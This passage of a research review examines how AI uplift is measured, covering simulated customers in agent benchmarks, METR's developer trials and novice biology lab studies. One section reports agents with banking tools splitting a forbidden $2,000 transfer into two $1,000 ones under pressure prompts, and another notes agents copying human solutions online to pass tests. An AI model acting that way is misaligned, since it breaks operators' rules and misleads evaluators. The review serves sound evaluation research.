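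*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) replaced simulated customers with 451 people on 165 shopping and airline tasks, keeping the support agent and the scoring identical. The simulated customers were more cooperative than the people and more like one another. Nobody seems to have made the same swap on the telecom tasks, where the customer also has to act. *UserProxyBench* (2026) adds that a simulated customer who leaks information, makes up the phone's state or stops early changes the task without necessarily changing the score. One simulated telecom customer volunteered its name at the start. Such a leak makes guided mode easier, while stopping early makes it harder.

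### Newer models

GPT-4.1 and o4-mini both came out in April 2025, and newer models pass nearly all the telecom tasks. LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom*, a leaderboard of developer-reported scores, lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 99.3% and GPT-5.4 at 98.9%. According to *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards*, GPT-5.5 then set a record in OpenAI's own tests.

No one appears to have published a repeat of the comparison between modes for these models, but a model that solves 99.3% of the tasks by guiding the customer could score at most 0.7 points higher in solo mode. The disadvantage of working through a cooperative simulated customer has therefore almost disappeared on these tasks.

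This may be weaker evidence than it looks, for two reasons. *UserProxyBench* describes how developers now use simulated users in training as well as in testing, so models may have become good at dealing with simulated customers in particular. Also, τ³-Bench, the successor to Barres and Dong's benchmark, corrects wrong answers and ambiguities in the older tasks, including the telecom ones, so scores from different versions aren't strictly comparable.

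The successor also has a test in which the customer speaks to the model. Text models that don't reason at length before answering solved about 54% of the tasks. Voice models solved 31% to 51% with clear audio, and 26% to 38% with background noise, interruptions and a poor connection. One misheard letter in a name or email address could stop the model from identifying the customer, and the rest of the task then failed. The text and voice results come from different models, but the further drop from clear to noisy audio comes from the conditions of the call.

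A 2026 model can also do much worse when it can't see results. *SimuVerity* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 on building engineering models in Simulink, a program for simulating systems such as motors and control circuits. The researchers took ten tasks that Claude did well and stopped it from running simulations, but let it keep the tools to build and compile its work. Its average score over three runs fell from 78.46 to 7.88. Some decline was likely because the tasks were chosen for their high scores, but not one this large. Claude handed in a finished file in only 53% of runs, down from 100%, so it didn't just make more undetected mistakes. The drop shows how much Claude depended on seeing results. No person took part, and someone relaying the results would have given Claude at least some feedback, so the test doesn't show how much it would lose by getting them second-hand.

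### The same request with and without tools

Letting a model act directly may change what it tries to do as well as what it can do. In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) gave two models the same requests to transfer money and the same rules in every condition. The rules capped each transfer at $1,000 and prohibited splitting a larger sum into several transfers. In one condition, the models could only write a reply. In the others, they could also operate a simulated bank, which either let forbidden transfers through or blocked them.

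The models were Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B, both openly available and old by 2026. Each model received 50 prompts for each of five kinds of request, under three conditions, for a total of 1,500 runs. The table gives the share of runs in which the model broke the rules, through what it wrote in the text-only condition and through what it did or tried to do when it had tools.

| Kind of request | Llama 3.1, text only | Llama 3.1, with tools | Mistral 7B, text only | Mistral 7B, with tools |
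|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 0% | 63% | 0% | 0% |
| Transfer described as an internal adjustment | 0% | 85% | 0% | 76% |
| Arithmetic needed first | 0% | 82% | 18% | 57% |
| Claimed administrative authority | 0% | 44% | 2% | 26% |
| Emergency | 0% | 12% | 18% | 18% |

When a model without tools was asked to move $2,000 as an internal correction, it replied that the sum was over the limit. With tools, it proposed two transfers of $1,000 and made both. Yu and colleagues describe both models as perfectly compliant in text, but their results for Mistral contradict that, since its rate in emergencies was 18% with or without tools.

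The researchers changed only whether the model had tools, so tools plausibly caused the difference on these prompts. But the two conditions also measure different things. A model that can only write cannot transfer money, so it loses nothing by declining and is telling the truth when it says it can't. In a closer match to a human-mediated condition, a bank clerk would ask the model how to handle the $2,000. If the model told the clerk to make two payments, it would have broken the rule through a person. The study had no such condition, so it can't show whether a model is more careful when it advises someone than when it acts.

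Yu and colleagues also argue that blocking forbidden actions hides how often a model attempts them. For Llama's arithmetic requests, they report attempts in 82% of cases but completed violations in only 41%. However, they measured completed violations in the version of the bank that blocked nothing, so blocking can't explain the difference. They report 100 runs, which would be 50 in each version, and 41 is exactly half of 82. Quite possibly, the model attempted violations equally often in both versions, and the completed share is lower only because half of the runs blocked them. Counting attempts is still sensible, but these figures don't show how much it adds.

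The study measures whether models obey a rule, not how skilled they are, and its results don't generalise far because it tests only one rule in one banking task. The researchers designed most of the prompts to pressure models into breaking the rule, and they expect lower rates of rule-breaking in everyday use. Moving money is also an ordinary request that becomes wrong only above a certain amount, whereas developers train models to refuse help with weapons because of the subject itself. Refusals of that kind may or may not hold up better when models have tools. The study still matters for comparisons, because a model that refuses in a chat but complies when it has tools will score higher with tools for reasons unrelated to ability. Assessors therefore need to count refusals separately in each condition.

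### When the person has something to add

People often improve the result, although the customer in τ²-bench mostly gets in the model's way. *Collaborative Gym* (Shao, Samuel and colleagues, December 2024) compared agents (models that use tools over many steps) working alone with agents working alongside people. The tasks were planning a trip, writing the survey of earlier work in a research paper, and analysing tables of data. In the main test, 99 people completed 150 sessions, 50 for each task, with an agent based on GPT-4o. Users preferred the joint result to the work of an agent acting alone in 86% of cases for travel plans, 74% for data analysis and 66% for survey sections. The 95% confidence interval for survey sections runs from 53% to 79%, so that advantage could be small.

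These people did more than act as relays. An agent working alone had only the opening request, and it couldn't have used any tool to find out which cities the traveller wanted to see. Users could also edit the shared document or run code themselves, which made up 21% to 32% of their actions, and they made sure that every session ended with a finished product. Part of the advantage may come from the judging, since people may prefer a plan they helped to write. More importantly, a good travel plan is by definition one that suits the traveller, so the traveller is bound to have something to contribute, whereas whether a phone has a signal doesn't depend on its owner's preferences.

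Collaboration caused problems here too. Shao and colleagues found communication failures in 65% of the sessions with people, such as agents not telling their partners what they were doing. They also ran the tasks with simulated partners, who had hidden knowledge and preferences, and a limit of 30 steps. The finished work was often better than what the agent produced alone, but the pairs usually finished less often. In travel planning, GPT-4o alone delivered a plan 87% of the time, with an average score of 0.59 out of 1. The better of its two collaborative versions delivered a plan 74% of the time, with an average score of 0.67. If missing plans count as zero, GPT-4o averages 0.52 alone and 0.49 with a partner. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still does better with a partner on this measure, averaging 0.64 compared with 0.57 alone.

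The form of the conversation also made a difference. Shao and colleagues had 20 professional travel planners and data analysts use two versions of the same agent. In one, person and agent had to take turns, as with an ordinary chatbot. In the other, either could act or write at any time. In both tasks, 70% preferred the version without turns. They could interrupt the agent as soon as they saw it going wrong, so mistakes could be corrected sooner. A chat-only trial may therefore understate what the same person and model could do with a shared workspace.

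One way to tell the two roles apart is to ask whether the person would still be needed if the model had full access to the equipment. John Smith would not be needed, because everything he knew about his phone was in its readings and every action he took followed the model's instructions. A traveller would still be needed, as would a data analyst who knows that one column of a table is unreliable. A person can also contribute by catching errors, though the novices in the biology study were poor at this.

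Knowledge doesn't guarantee an easy collaboration, though. The people writing survey sections often knew their subject well and had firm views about how to organise it, but this task had the lowest win rate and the lowest satisfaction, at 3.06 out of 5. They often had to direct the agent step by step. In a dangerous task with a fixed goal, personal taste matters little, so the person contributes expertise, the ability to notice mistakes and, where the model has no machine to control, physical work. A novice following instructions contributes mainly physical work, and is closer to John Smith than to the data analyst. A trained specialist could be closer to the analyst, and a trial with novices wouldn't show this.

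## Software work: developers with AI tools and an agent on its own

Experienced programmers can add a lot to a model's work because they know their code, can run it and can recognise mistakes. METR ran a trial to test whether AI tools made such programmers faster, then gave some of the trial's tasks to a model working alone.

### Developers with and without AI

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial that ran from February to June 2025 with 16 developers from large open-source projects, where anyone can read the code and propose changes. The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged more than a million lines of code. Participants were paid $150 an hour.

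Each developer listed real tasks the project needed, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A separate simulated coin flip for each task then decided whether the developer could use AI on it. Because the tasks were fixed before the coin flip, nobody could look more productive by splitting one job into several after learning the result. The same developers worked under both conditions, so the comparison didn't depend on finding two groups of equal skill.

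When the coin flip allowed AI, developers could use any tool they liked, or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Cursor's agent could search and edit files and run commands, so this wasn't a chat-only condition. Developers could let the model act, do the work themselves or mix the two. They then submitted the finished change to the project, where another developer typically reviewed it, and made whatever corrections the reviewer wanted. At the end they reported how long all of this had taken. The trial measured

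change in time = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1.

Developers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without. The tasks took 19% longer with AI allowed (confidence interval 2% to 39%). If performance means speed, the uplift ratio U is 1/1.19, or about 0.84. The raw averages differed by 34%, but the developers' forecasts indicated that the AI-allowed tasks were slightly harder, and the 19% figure corrects for that.

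The developers wrongly believed that AI saved them time. Before starting, they expected it to cut their time by 24%, and after finishing they still thought it had cut it by 20%. Economics experts predicted a saving of 39%, and machine learning experts predicted 38%. The developers could tell fairly well which tasks would take longer (the correlations between their forecasts and the actual times were about 0.6, where 1 would be perfect), but they couldn't tell whether AI was helping. An assessor who relies on participants' opinions of a model could therefore get even the direction of the effect wrong.

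Screen recordings and tool data suggest some possible reasons for the slowdown. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the model's suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to its code. They spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output, and another 4% waiting for it. AI slowed them down more on tasks they knew well. Becker and colleagues treat these explanations as speculative, because the trial was too small to test them separately.

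The 19% figure is based on times recorded by the developers themselves, who knew whether they were allowed AI, although other ways of measuring the outcome gave similar results. It measures the effect of being allowed to use AI, and developers didn't use it in about 16% of the AI-allowed tasks with labelled recordings. The setting was also hard for AI. Becker and colleagues say their result is consistent with large gains on small new projects or in unfamiliar code. A novice attempting something dangerous is almost by definition doing unfamiliar work, so the trial provides little evidence about how much a model would help that person.

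### The agent's attempts at the same work

In its *Research Update* (August 2025), METR had Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 of these tasks alone, in a basic harness. The tasks came from two of the trial's projects and had taken human developers 1.3 hours on average. METR set up the software each task needed, so the agent could start work immediately.

METR first scored the agent's work with automated tests, which are small programs that check whether code gives the right output. The developers who originally did the work had written these tests, and the agent couldn't see them. The agent passed all the tests for a task 38% of the time, plus or minus 19 percentage points. METR staff then reviewed one attempt per task, 15 in total, and judged that the project couldn't use any of them without substantial extra work.

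The table shows what was wrong with those 15, four of which had passed the tests.

| Problem | Share of the 11 attempts that failed the tests | Share of the 4 attempts that passed the tests |
|---|---|---|
| The code did not do its main job correctly | 100% | 25% |
| The agent had not written adequate tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation was missing or below the project's standard | 89% | 75% |
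| Formatting or similar checks failed | 73% | 75% |
| The code was hard to read, fragile or otherwise poor | 64% | 50% |

Every attempt had at least three of these problems. Attempts that passed the tests had the other four problems at rates similar to those that failed, but one of the two groups had only four attempts, so a large difference could have gone unnoticed.

METR estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to make an attempt usable, or 26 minutes if it had passed the tests, though METR calls these estimates very rough. Both are well under the 1.3 hours that the original work took, yet developers in the trial were slower with AI tools. The most likely explanation is that the 42 minutes doesn't include all the work a developer has to do. METR's reviewers had the correct human solution to compare with, while a developer has to read the AI's code and work out what is wrong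 with it. The developer also has to write the request, wait, and sometimes give up and start again.

The agent could act directly, but it also got only one attempt and did not get the last part of the feedback loop, in which someone reviews the finished work and asks for changes. The developers in the trial could correct their work after review. METR notes that many of the agent's problems might be easy to fix individually, for instance by telling it that it forgot the documentation.

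### What the two scores measure

METR's staff did not decide what goes into these projects, and they may have been too strict. METR (2026) addressed this in a larger test with four maintainers, the developers who approve changes to a project. They reviewed 296 AI-written changes from five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. They did not know whether a person or an AI had written each change. Nearly all had passed the automated tests of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems.

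The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that their projects had accepted years earlier, and they approved only 68% of them. This shows how much reviewers vary, and it makes 68% a fairer baseline than 100%. If maintainers approved 34% of a model's changes, METR counted that as 50% of the human level. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests. They rejected some changes for poor style, but others because the code broke something else or didn't solve the problem.

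The human comparison isn't perfect. Maintainers might have recognised old changes to their own projects, and the human developers had originally been able to revise their work, while the models were not. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models were incapable of passing review, and it thinks better instructions could solve many of the problems.

Both tests matter for comparing people to a model working alone. Assessors often score the model-alone condition with automated tests because these take little effort to run and give the same result every time. They often judge people by a finished product. If METR had compared the agent's 38% success rate with the developers' completed work, the agent would have appeared able to do over a third of their job, even though none of the attempts that staff reviewed was ready to use. The synergy ratio S can't be calculated from these studies because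 the trial measured hours and the follow-up measured success rates. An assessor who wants to calculate S has to score both conditions by the same standard and give both the same chance to revise.

The stricter standard isn't automatically the right one for assessing misuse. Someone who needs a harmful program to work once has no use for documentation or tidy formatting. Three of the four attempts that passed METR's tests did their main job correctly, which might be enough for this person. Automated scoring also suits some cyber tasks, because a program can check whether an attack reached its goal. But tests can count a success even when the model didn't solve the problem itself. In several of METR's runs, the agent found the human solution online, and METR had to read through the runs to exclude these cases. When a project's success depends on many things that no program can check, assessing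 it requires a human judge or a physical result.

### Losing the group that works without AI

METR started a second trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, February 2026) reported that the results were unreliable, mainly because more and more developers refused to take part if it meant working without AI.

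| Developers | Change in time with AI allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 16 developers, February to June 2025 | 19% longer | 2% longer to 39% longer |
| 10 of the same developers, from August 2025 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| 47 new developers, from August 2025 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both newer intervals include zero, so the data alone don't show that AI saved time. But METR (2026) believes that developers gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, and that its estimates probably understate the gain.

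Developers could distort the result by choosing which tasks to submit. Between 30% and 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours without it. Suppose a developer has one task like that and nine others that take two hours either way. All ten take 38 hours without AI and 20 hours with it, so AI saves almost half the time. If the developer holds back the long task, the other nine take 18 hours either way, and AI appears to make no difference. The coin flip can't correct this because it only assigns the tasks that developers submit.

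Refusing to join has the same effect on a larger scale, since the people who gain most from AI are the most likely to stay away. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, so the lower pay probably explains some of the refusals. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), an outside reanalysis, estimated that AI saved 6% of the time overall but 12% on tasks where developers had predicted a large saving. Developers evidently had some idea of where AI would help, so the tasks they held back could well have shown larger gains.

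Some developers were also less likely to finish tasks that the coin flip assigned them to do without AI, and one finished none of them. This is worse than holding tasks back, because it removes tasks from only one side of the comparison. If developers abandon the tasks that are slowest by hand, the remaining ones make working without AI look faster than it is. Tasks also became harder to time, because developers often did something else while waiting for an agent.

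A trial of dangerous capabilities avoids part of this problem because the assessors choose the task, so participants can't hold back tasks they dislike. Participants can still drop out or secretly use AI, and those who agree to work without it may become unusual. The baseline also becomes less informative as AI spreads. Once almost everyone has an older model, few people are choosing between a new model and no AI, though comparing the two still shows how much AI has added in total.

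METR listed several alternatives, including shorter and better-paid experiments, assigning whole people to work with or without AI, and giving everyone the same task. It has since piloted a version of the last one. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a program that trains a model. METR randomly gave them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, which made them 1.8 times as fast. Nobody had to work without AI, so there was less reason to refuse. But for the same reason, the design measures only how much more a newer model helps than an older one, not U.

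### More code and finished software

Company records of what developers did before and after adopting AI offer another way to deal with the missing control group. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company set a goal of doubling the number of accepted pull requests (proposed code changes) per engineer. It put no limit on spending on AI tools.

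The average number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Not all of this was due to AI. When the researchers compared developers with their own earlier output and with colleagues in the same month, their main estimate was a 1.46-fold increase. Output rose only about 12% when a developer started using AI, but kept growing with use. The gain was clear in newer code but small and statistically uncertain in code begun before 2022. This fits the slowdown that METR's 2025 trial found in old, large projects, and suggests that the trial and later reports of large gains may both be right about their own settings.

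Developers chose when to start using AI and how heavily, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Other statistical methods put the average effect of adoption between about 14% and 42%, and the lower estimates could be due to chance. The researchers checked whether developers were splitting their work into smaller pull requests to meet the target, and found that the typical pull request had grown larger.

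The company was handing over the checking of code to AI as well as the writing. By the end, AI had written about 90% of pull requests, and each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share reviewed by at least one human fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%. Developers didn't have to undo a larger share of changes, which counts against a sudden collapse in quality, but He and colleagues say their data don't show what the extra code was worth.

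*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), a broader study of more than 100,000 developers, suggests that much of the extra code never became finished software. It compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers from a year earlier. Using every kind of tool studied raised the number of saved code changes by 180%, but projects by only 50% and releases by 30%. In four app stores, the number of new apps mostly grew, but people's total use of new apps did not. Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to steps that still depend on people, such as reviewing code and preparing a release. A harmful project with many steps could have similar bottlenecks, so a large improvement on one step doesn't imply an equal improvement in the chance of finishing.

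A study by Fiona Chen and James Stratton of Harvard had similar results. According to a Czech news report, Centrum.cz's *AI píše o třetinu víc kódu. Jenže hotového softwaru nepřibývá*, companies that adopted AI agents produced about 30% more code, but the number of completed tasks did not change significantly. The average review took 49% longer.

Time saved can also be a poor measure of value when AI changes which tasks people choose. *Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) separates the gain on tasks people already did, the gain on tasks they do now, and the gain in the value of their work. A developer might use AI to build an elaborate chart in ten minutes that would have taken a day by hand. The chart may still be worth very little, because the developer would never have spent a day on it.

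Surveys don't settle how much value AI adds. In a survey by METR (2026), respondents estimated that AI had doubled the value of their work by March 2026. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they remembered how wrong the developers in the first trial had been. In informal polls at Anthropic in October 2026, staff estimated that AI sped up their work by as much as 12 times. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR, which had access to the company's internal data, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, partly because one person working faster doesn't speed up a whole company as much.

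## Novices with a chatbot in a real laboratory

The AI tools in METR's trials could edit and run the developers' code. A chatbot can't do physical lab work, so a person has to carry out everything it suggests and tell it what happened. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest trial of how much such advice helps people with almost no laboratory experience. Participants with access to models did no better on the main outcome than those with only the internet. A later study of the participants' conversations and notebooks traced many of the failures to bad plans, so the result is a poorer guide to newer models than it first appeared.

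### Eight weeks without a teacher

Active Site, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the trial from June to August 2025 with 153 people from the Boston area. Most (81%) were undergraduates, and half were in biological fields, but nobody had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. They came to a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions, or 156 hours in all.

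A statistician from outside the team randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. These models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests, so a poor result couldn't be due to the filters. Everyone had four hours of training in how to use AI before learning which group they were in.

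The study had five tasks. The three core tasks were keeping human cells alive (cell culture), joining pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus. Together they model how someone might make a virus from its genetic sequence. The other two were handling small volumes of liquid, as a warm-up, and measuring genetic material. The team chose low-risk materials and kept the tasks separate so that completing all of them would not produce anything dangerous.

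For each task, participants received a goal but no instructions. They had to find a method, work out what the equipment did and order the right supplies from a list that included irrelevant ones. Staff gave safety training but no technical help. Participants could try each task as often as they liked and work on several at once, but they couldn't start on the virus until they had succeeded with the cells.

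The participants did all the handling and reporting, so this was a chat-only condition. The control group could search the web, watch videos and read discussion forums, but the team blocked AI tools, email and messaging. Neither group was supposed to study the tasks at home.

Two couriers collected the samples under code numbers and mixed the two groups' samples together, so the scientists who tested them didn't know who had used a model. The 25 people who left early or missed too many sessions counted as failures. This lowers both groups' success rates but keeps the comparison between the groups as the statistician originally drew them. Four people in the control group admitted to occasionally using AI, and leaving them out changed none of the conclusions.

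### The main outcome

The main outcome was success at all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The uplift ratio U was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The table also gives success rates for individual tasks, taken from Active Site's summary.

| Task | Internet and models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
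| Handling small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Joining pieces of DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring genetic material | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

People with models did better on four of the five tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant among all participants.

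Fewer people completed the core tasks than forecasters had expected. In a companion study, experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the group with models would succeed. Active Site had planned for even higher rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, based on pilot runs, and had chosen the size of the trial accordingly. Because far fewer people succeeded, the trial was much less able to detect a difference between the groups than its designers had intended.

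### What the trial could have missed

How big would the models' effect have had to be for the trial to find it reliably? Hong and colleagues don't give a single figure, but a standard formula provides a rough one. Let p₀ be the success rate without models and p₁ the rate with them. The number of people needed in each group is about

n = (1.645 + 0.84)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₁ − p₀)².

The 1.645 comes from the trial's significance test, which checked only for an improvement and allowed a 5% risk of a false alarm. The 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. With p₀ at 6.6% and p₁ at 20%, the formula gives 6.18 × (0.062 + 0.160) / 0.134², or about 76 people per group, almost exactly the number in the trial. The trial could therefore reliably detect only a rise of roughly threefold or more, from 6.6% to at least 20%. The exact test that Hong and colleagues used is slightly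 stricter than this formula, so the smallest rise the trial could reliably detect is probably a little larger.

The researchers' own calculations fit this estimate. The trial had a 73% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 3, which from this baseline means a rise to about 17%. It had only a 36% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2, which would nearly double the success rate to about 12%. By the same formula, reliably detecting a true doubling would take about 250 people per group.

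An assessor would want to know about a doubling. The confidence interval stops at 2.62, so the trial is good evidence against a very large effect for these models and participants. It can't distinguish a moderate benefit from no benefit, or even from some harm. Two more successes among the 77 people with models would have put them ahead.

### Signs of a smaller benefit

Cell culture provides the best evidence that the models helped. The success rates were 68.8% with models and 55.3% without (P = 0.059). Among people who attended nearly every session, they were 79.7% and 62.5%, a significant difference (P = 0.025). The group with models also succeeded about six days sooner on average and needed fewer attempts. The significant result is only suggestive, because Hong and colleagues tested four tasks separately without adjusting for the higher chance of a false positive, and the model might have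 influenced who kept attending. However, success rate, speed and number of attempts all favored the group with models.

To use more of the data, the researchers pooled all five tasks in a statistical model that allows for differences in difficulty between tasks and in skill between people. They estimated that AI models would multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If the statistical model is right, this interval contains the true value with 95% probability. The researchers chose this analysis post hoc, after seeing that few people had succeeded. They tried several statistical models, picked one by a standard test of predictive accuracy, and got broadly similar pooled estimates from the others. That similarity makes the figure more credible, though it is still weaker evidence than a planned result.

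The 1.42 is also a figure for one task, and a project needs several. The pooled estimate for completing all three core tasks is only 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35). If people became 1.42 times as likely to succeed at each task, and success at each were independent, their chance of completing all three would be 2.9 times as high. But someone who is good at one task is probably good at the others, and the models didn't help people finish the DNA task at all.

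Success rates also leave out the progress of people who completed most of a task but didn't finish. Hong and colleagues divided the four main tasks into 22 steps and counted how many people in each group completed each one. The group with models was ahead at 21 of them, all but the last step of the DNA task. These 21 results aren't independent evidence, because if more people in one group start a task, that group will tend to be ahead at every later step too. An analysis based on the furthest step each person reached avoids this problem, and it put the probability that models helped at between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

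More participants with models than without them started the tasks, which could matter as much for misuse as their progress afterwards. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (Sandbrink, 2023) warned that AI assistants could make a laboratory feat seem more achievable, which would lead more people to try it and raise the chance that one of them succeeds. The trial can't show how many people would try something unprompted, because everyone in it had already signed up to do the tasks.

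### Describing a procedure and performing it

An earlier, smaller study examined whether AI uplift on written tasks carries over to laboratory work. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (December 2025) describes this pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre. Its researchers distinguish between using AI to describe how to make something dangerous and being able to make it, and they call an improvement in the second ability "real uplift". Most previous studies had measured the first, for instance by having experts grade a participant's written plan.

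Ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to get bacteria to produce a harmless protein, which takes about three days. Five had the internet and OpenAI's o1, and five had the internet alone. On the first attempt, three of the five with o1 finished, compared with one of the five without. If o1 made no difference, random assignment would still produce a split at least this favourable to the o1 group about a quarter of the time. After a second attempt, four people with o1 had finished. The researchers give a total of three for the control group, but they describe only two successes, one on each attempt.

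The pilot also differed from Active Site's trial in that an expert helped anyone who got stuck, sometimes by suggesting how to word another prompt. Participants with poor prompting skills may therefore have got further than they would have alone. The researchers acknowledge that this help makes the success rates an unreliable measure of what novices can do.

The staff's observations from the pilot are more useful than its success rates because they suggest where a model helps or gets in the way. An early version used a ChatGPT model that could communicate by video and speech. It repeatedly gave instructions to press a red button on machines that had none, and people found the video and speech distracting and went back to text. The red-button error stopped with o1, but its answers were so long that reading them slowed people down. Almost all the failures on the first attempt came on the second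 day.

From this experience the Los Alamos researchers conclude that studies of uplift shouldn't aim for statistical significance. They argue that people differ too much in aptitude and motivation, and that studies will be too small. They recommend dividing a procedure into segments, letting everyone attempt each segment even after failing the one before, and recording as much as possible. The advice about segments is good. In Active Site's trial, people who failed at cell culture never got to try producing the virus, so there is no record of how they would have done. The argument against significance tests is weaker, because random assignment is meant to deal with differences between people if enough of them take part. In the pilot, people with o1 were three times as likely to finish on the first attempt, and a reader without a significance test might take that ratio seriously. Active Site's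 trial, which had fifteen times as many people and used a different procedure, found nothing close to it.

### A recount of the DNA task

The DNA task had the most puzzling result in Active Site's trial. It was the only task where people with models did worse than people without them, even though it began with a problem that needed no manual skill. Participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a list of 17 and the right method for joining them. All the information they needed was in text they could give to a model.

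In the original count, 60 of the 77 people with models requested materials, and 56 of those requests included the correct pieces. Only 12 people then produced the correct DNA. By that count, 44 people seemed to have had the right materials but failed at the hands-on work.

Researchers at SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and RAND, a research institute, went back to the participants' conversations and notebooks. Their paper, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), reports that many people had ordered the correct pieces along with others, then used the wrong ones. The original count recorded these people as correct because their orders included the correct pieces. The new count is based on the pieces each person tried to join in their last attempt.

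| What happened to the 77 people with models | Original count | Recount |
|---|---|---|
| Never requested materials | 17 | 17 |
| Chose the wrong pieces | 4 | 27 |
| Chose the right pieces but the wrong method | Not counted | 4 |
| Had the right materials or plan but did not succeed | 44 | 17 |
| Succeeded | 12 | 12 |

In the recount, 33 people used the right pieces, and 29 of them also used the right method. Twelve of those 29 succeeded, or 41%. On the original count, the success rate at the bench appeared to be 12 out of 56, or 21%. The recount changes the explanation of the failures, but not the number of successes or the comparison between people with and without models. On the original count, 44 of the 65 people who didn't succeed appeared to have failed despite having the right materials. In the recount, only 17 failed with a plan that could have worked.

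Rodriguez and colleagues describe 41% as the highest possible success rate at the bench, because the 31 people with a bad plan might have failed even with a perfect one. If all of them would have, the true rate is 12 out of 60, or 20%. People who could find the right plan were probably also more careful or more able in the laboratory, so the other 31 would be unlikely to match their 41%. That makes 41% a reasonable upper estimate, though not a mathematical limit. With only 29 people, chance alone gives it a margin of error from about 26% to 59%.

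Counting only the last attempt may raise the figure further. Someone might join the right pieces, mishandle the experiment, wrongly blame the pieces, and switch to others. The recount would then record a bad plan, although the original problem was the handling, which is the same confusion as with the calendar program.

If all 60 people who requested materials had received and followed a workable plan, and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 people would have completed the task. That is 32% of the 77, compared with 18% of the internet group, and U for this task would have been about 1.75 instead of 0.85. But if none of the 31 could have done the practical work, good advice would have made no difference. These rough calculations from the recount leave out any extra help at the bench, but they show that the effect of good advice depends heavily on whether those 31 people could have done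 the practical work, which nobody measured.

The recount covers only the people who had models. To explain why models gave no advantage, we also need to know how often the internet group used the wrong pieces. Hong and colleagues report that both groups requested correct materials at similar rates, and that people with models made their first request sooner. But the recount showed that a correct request is a poor guide to what someone went on to use, so this comparison is unreliable. Doing the same recount for the internet group would settle the question. If that group made just as many bad plans, the models failed to help where they should have been most useful, and if it made fewer, the models actively misled people.

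### Bad advice and poor questions

The models were only partly to blame for the 31 bad plans. A person may leave out half the list, ignore a correct answer, or ask for a method before saying what the pieces are. But Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, and Hong and colleagues had already noticed them producing wrong sequences and recommending the wrong materials for this task. In the Hindustan Times report *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, described answers that "looked plausible but were wrong". A novice is unlikely to spot such answers, as the written biology questions also showed.

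Participants also appear to have had trouble using the models. They wrote 23 prompts a day on average, but their use over the trial ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens (the fragments of words that models process). Two in five never uploaded an image, even though a photograph is the quickest way to show what a dish of cells looks like. As the weeks passed, people with models came to see them as less helpful, while people without them became more convinced that a model would have helped.

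Participants who used the models more or uploaded more images were not clearly more successful at cell culture. Hong and colleagues take this as a sign that using a model well requires skills that their four-hour training didn't provide. They may be right, but the comparison is weak because participants decided for themselves how much to ask. Someone whose cells keep dying has more reason to ask questions, which would hide a benefit even if every answer helped.

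### How much of a barrier is manual skill?

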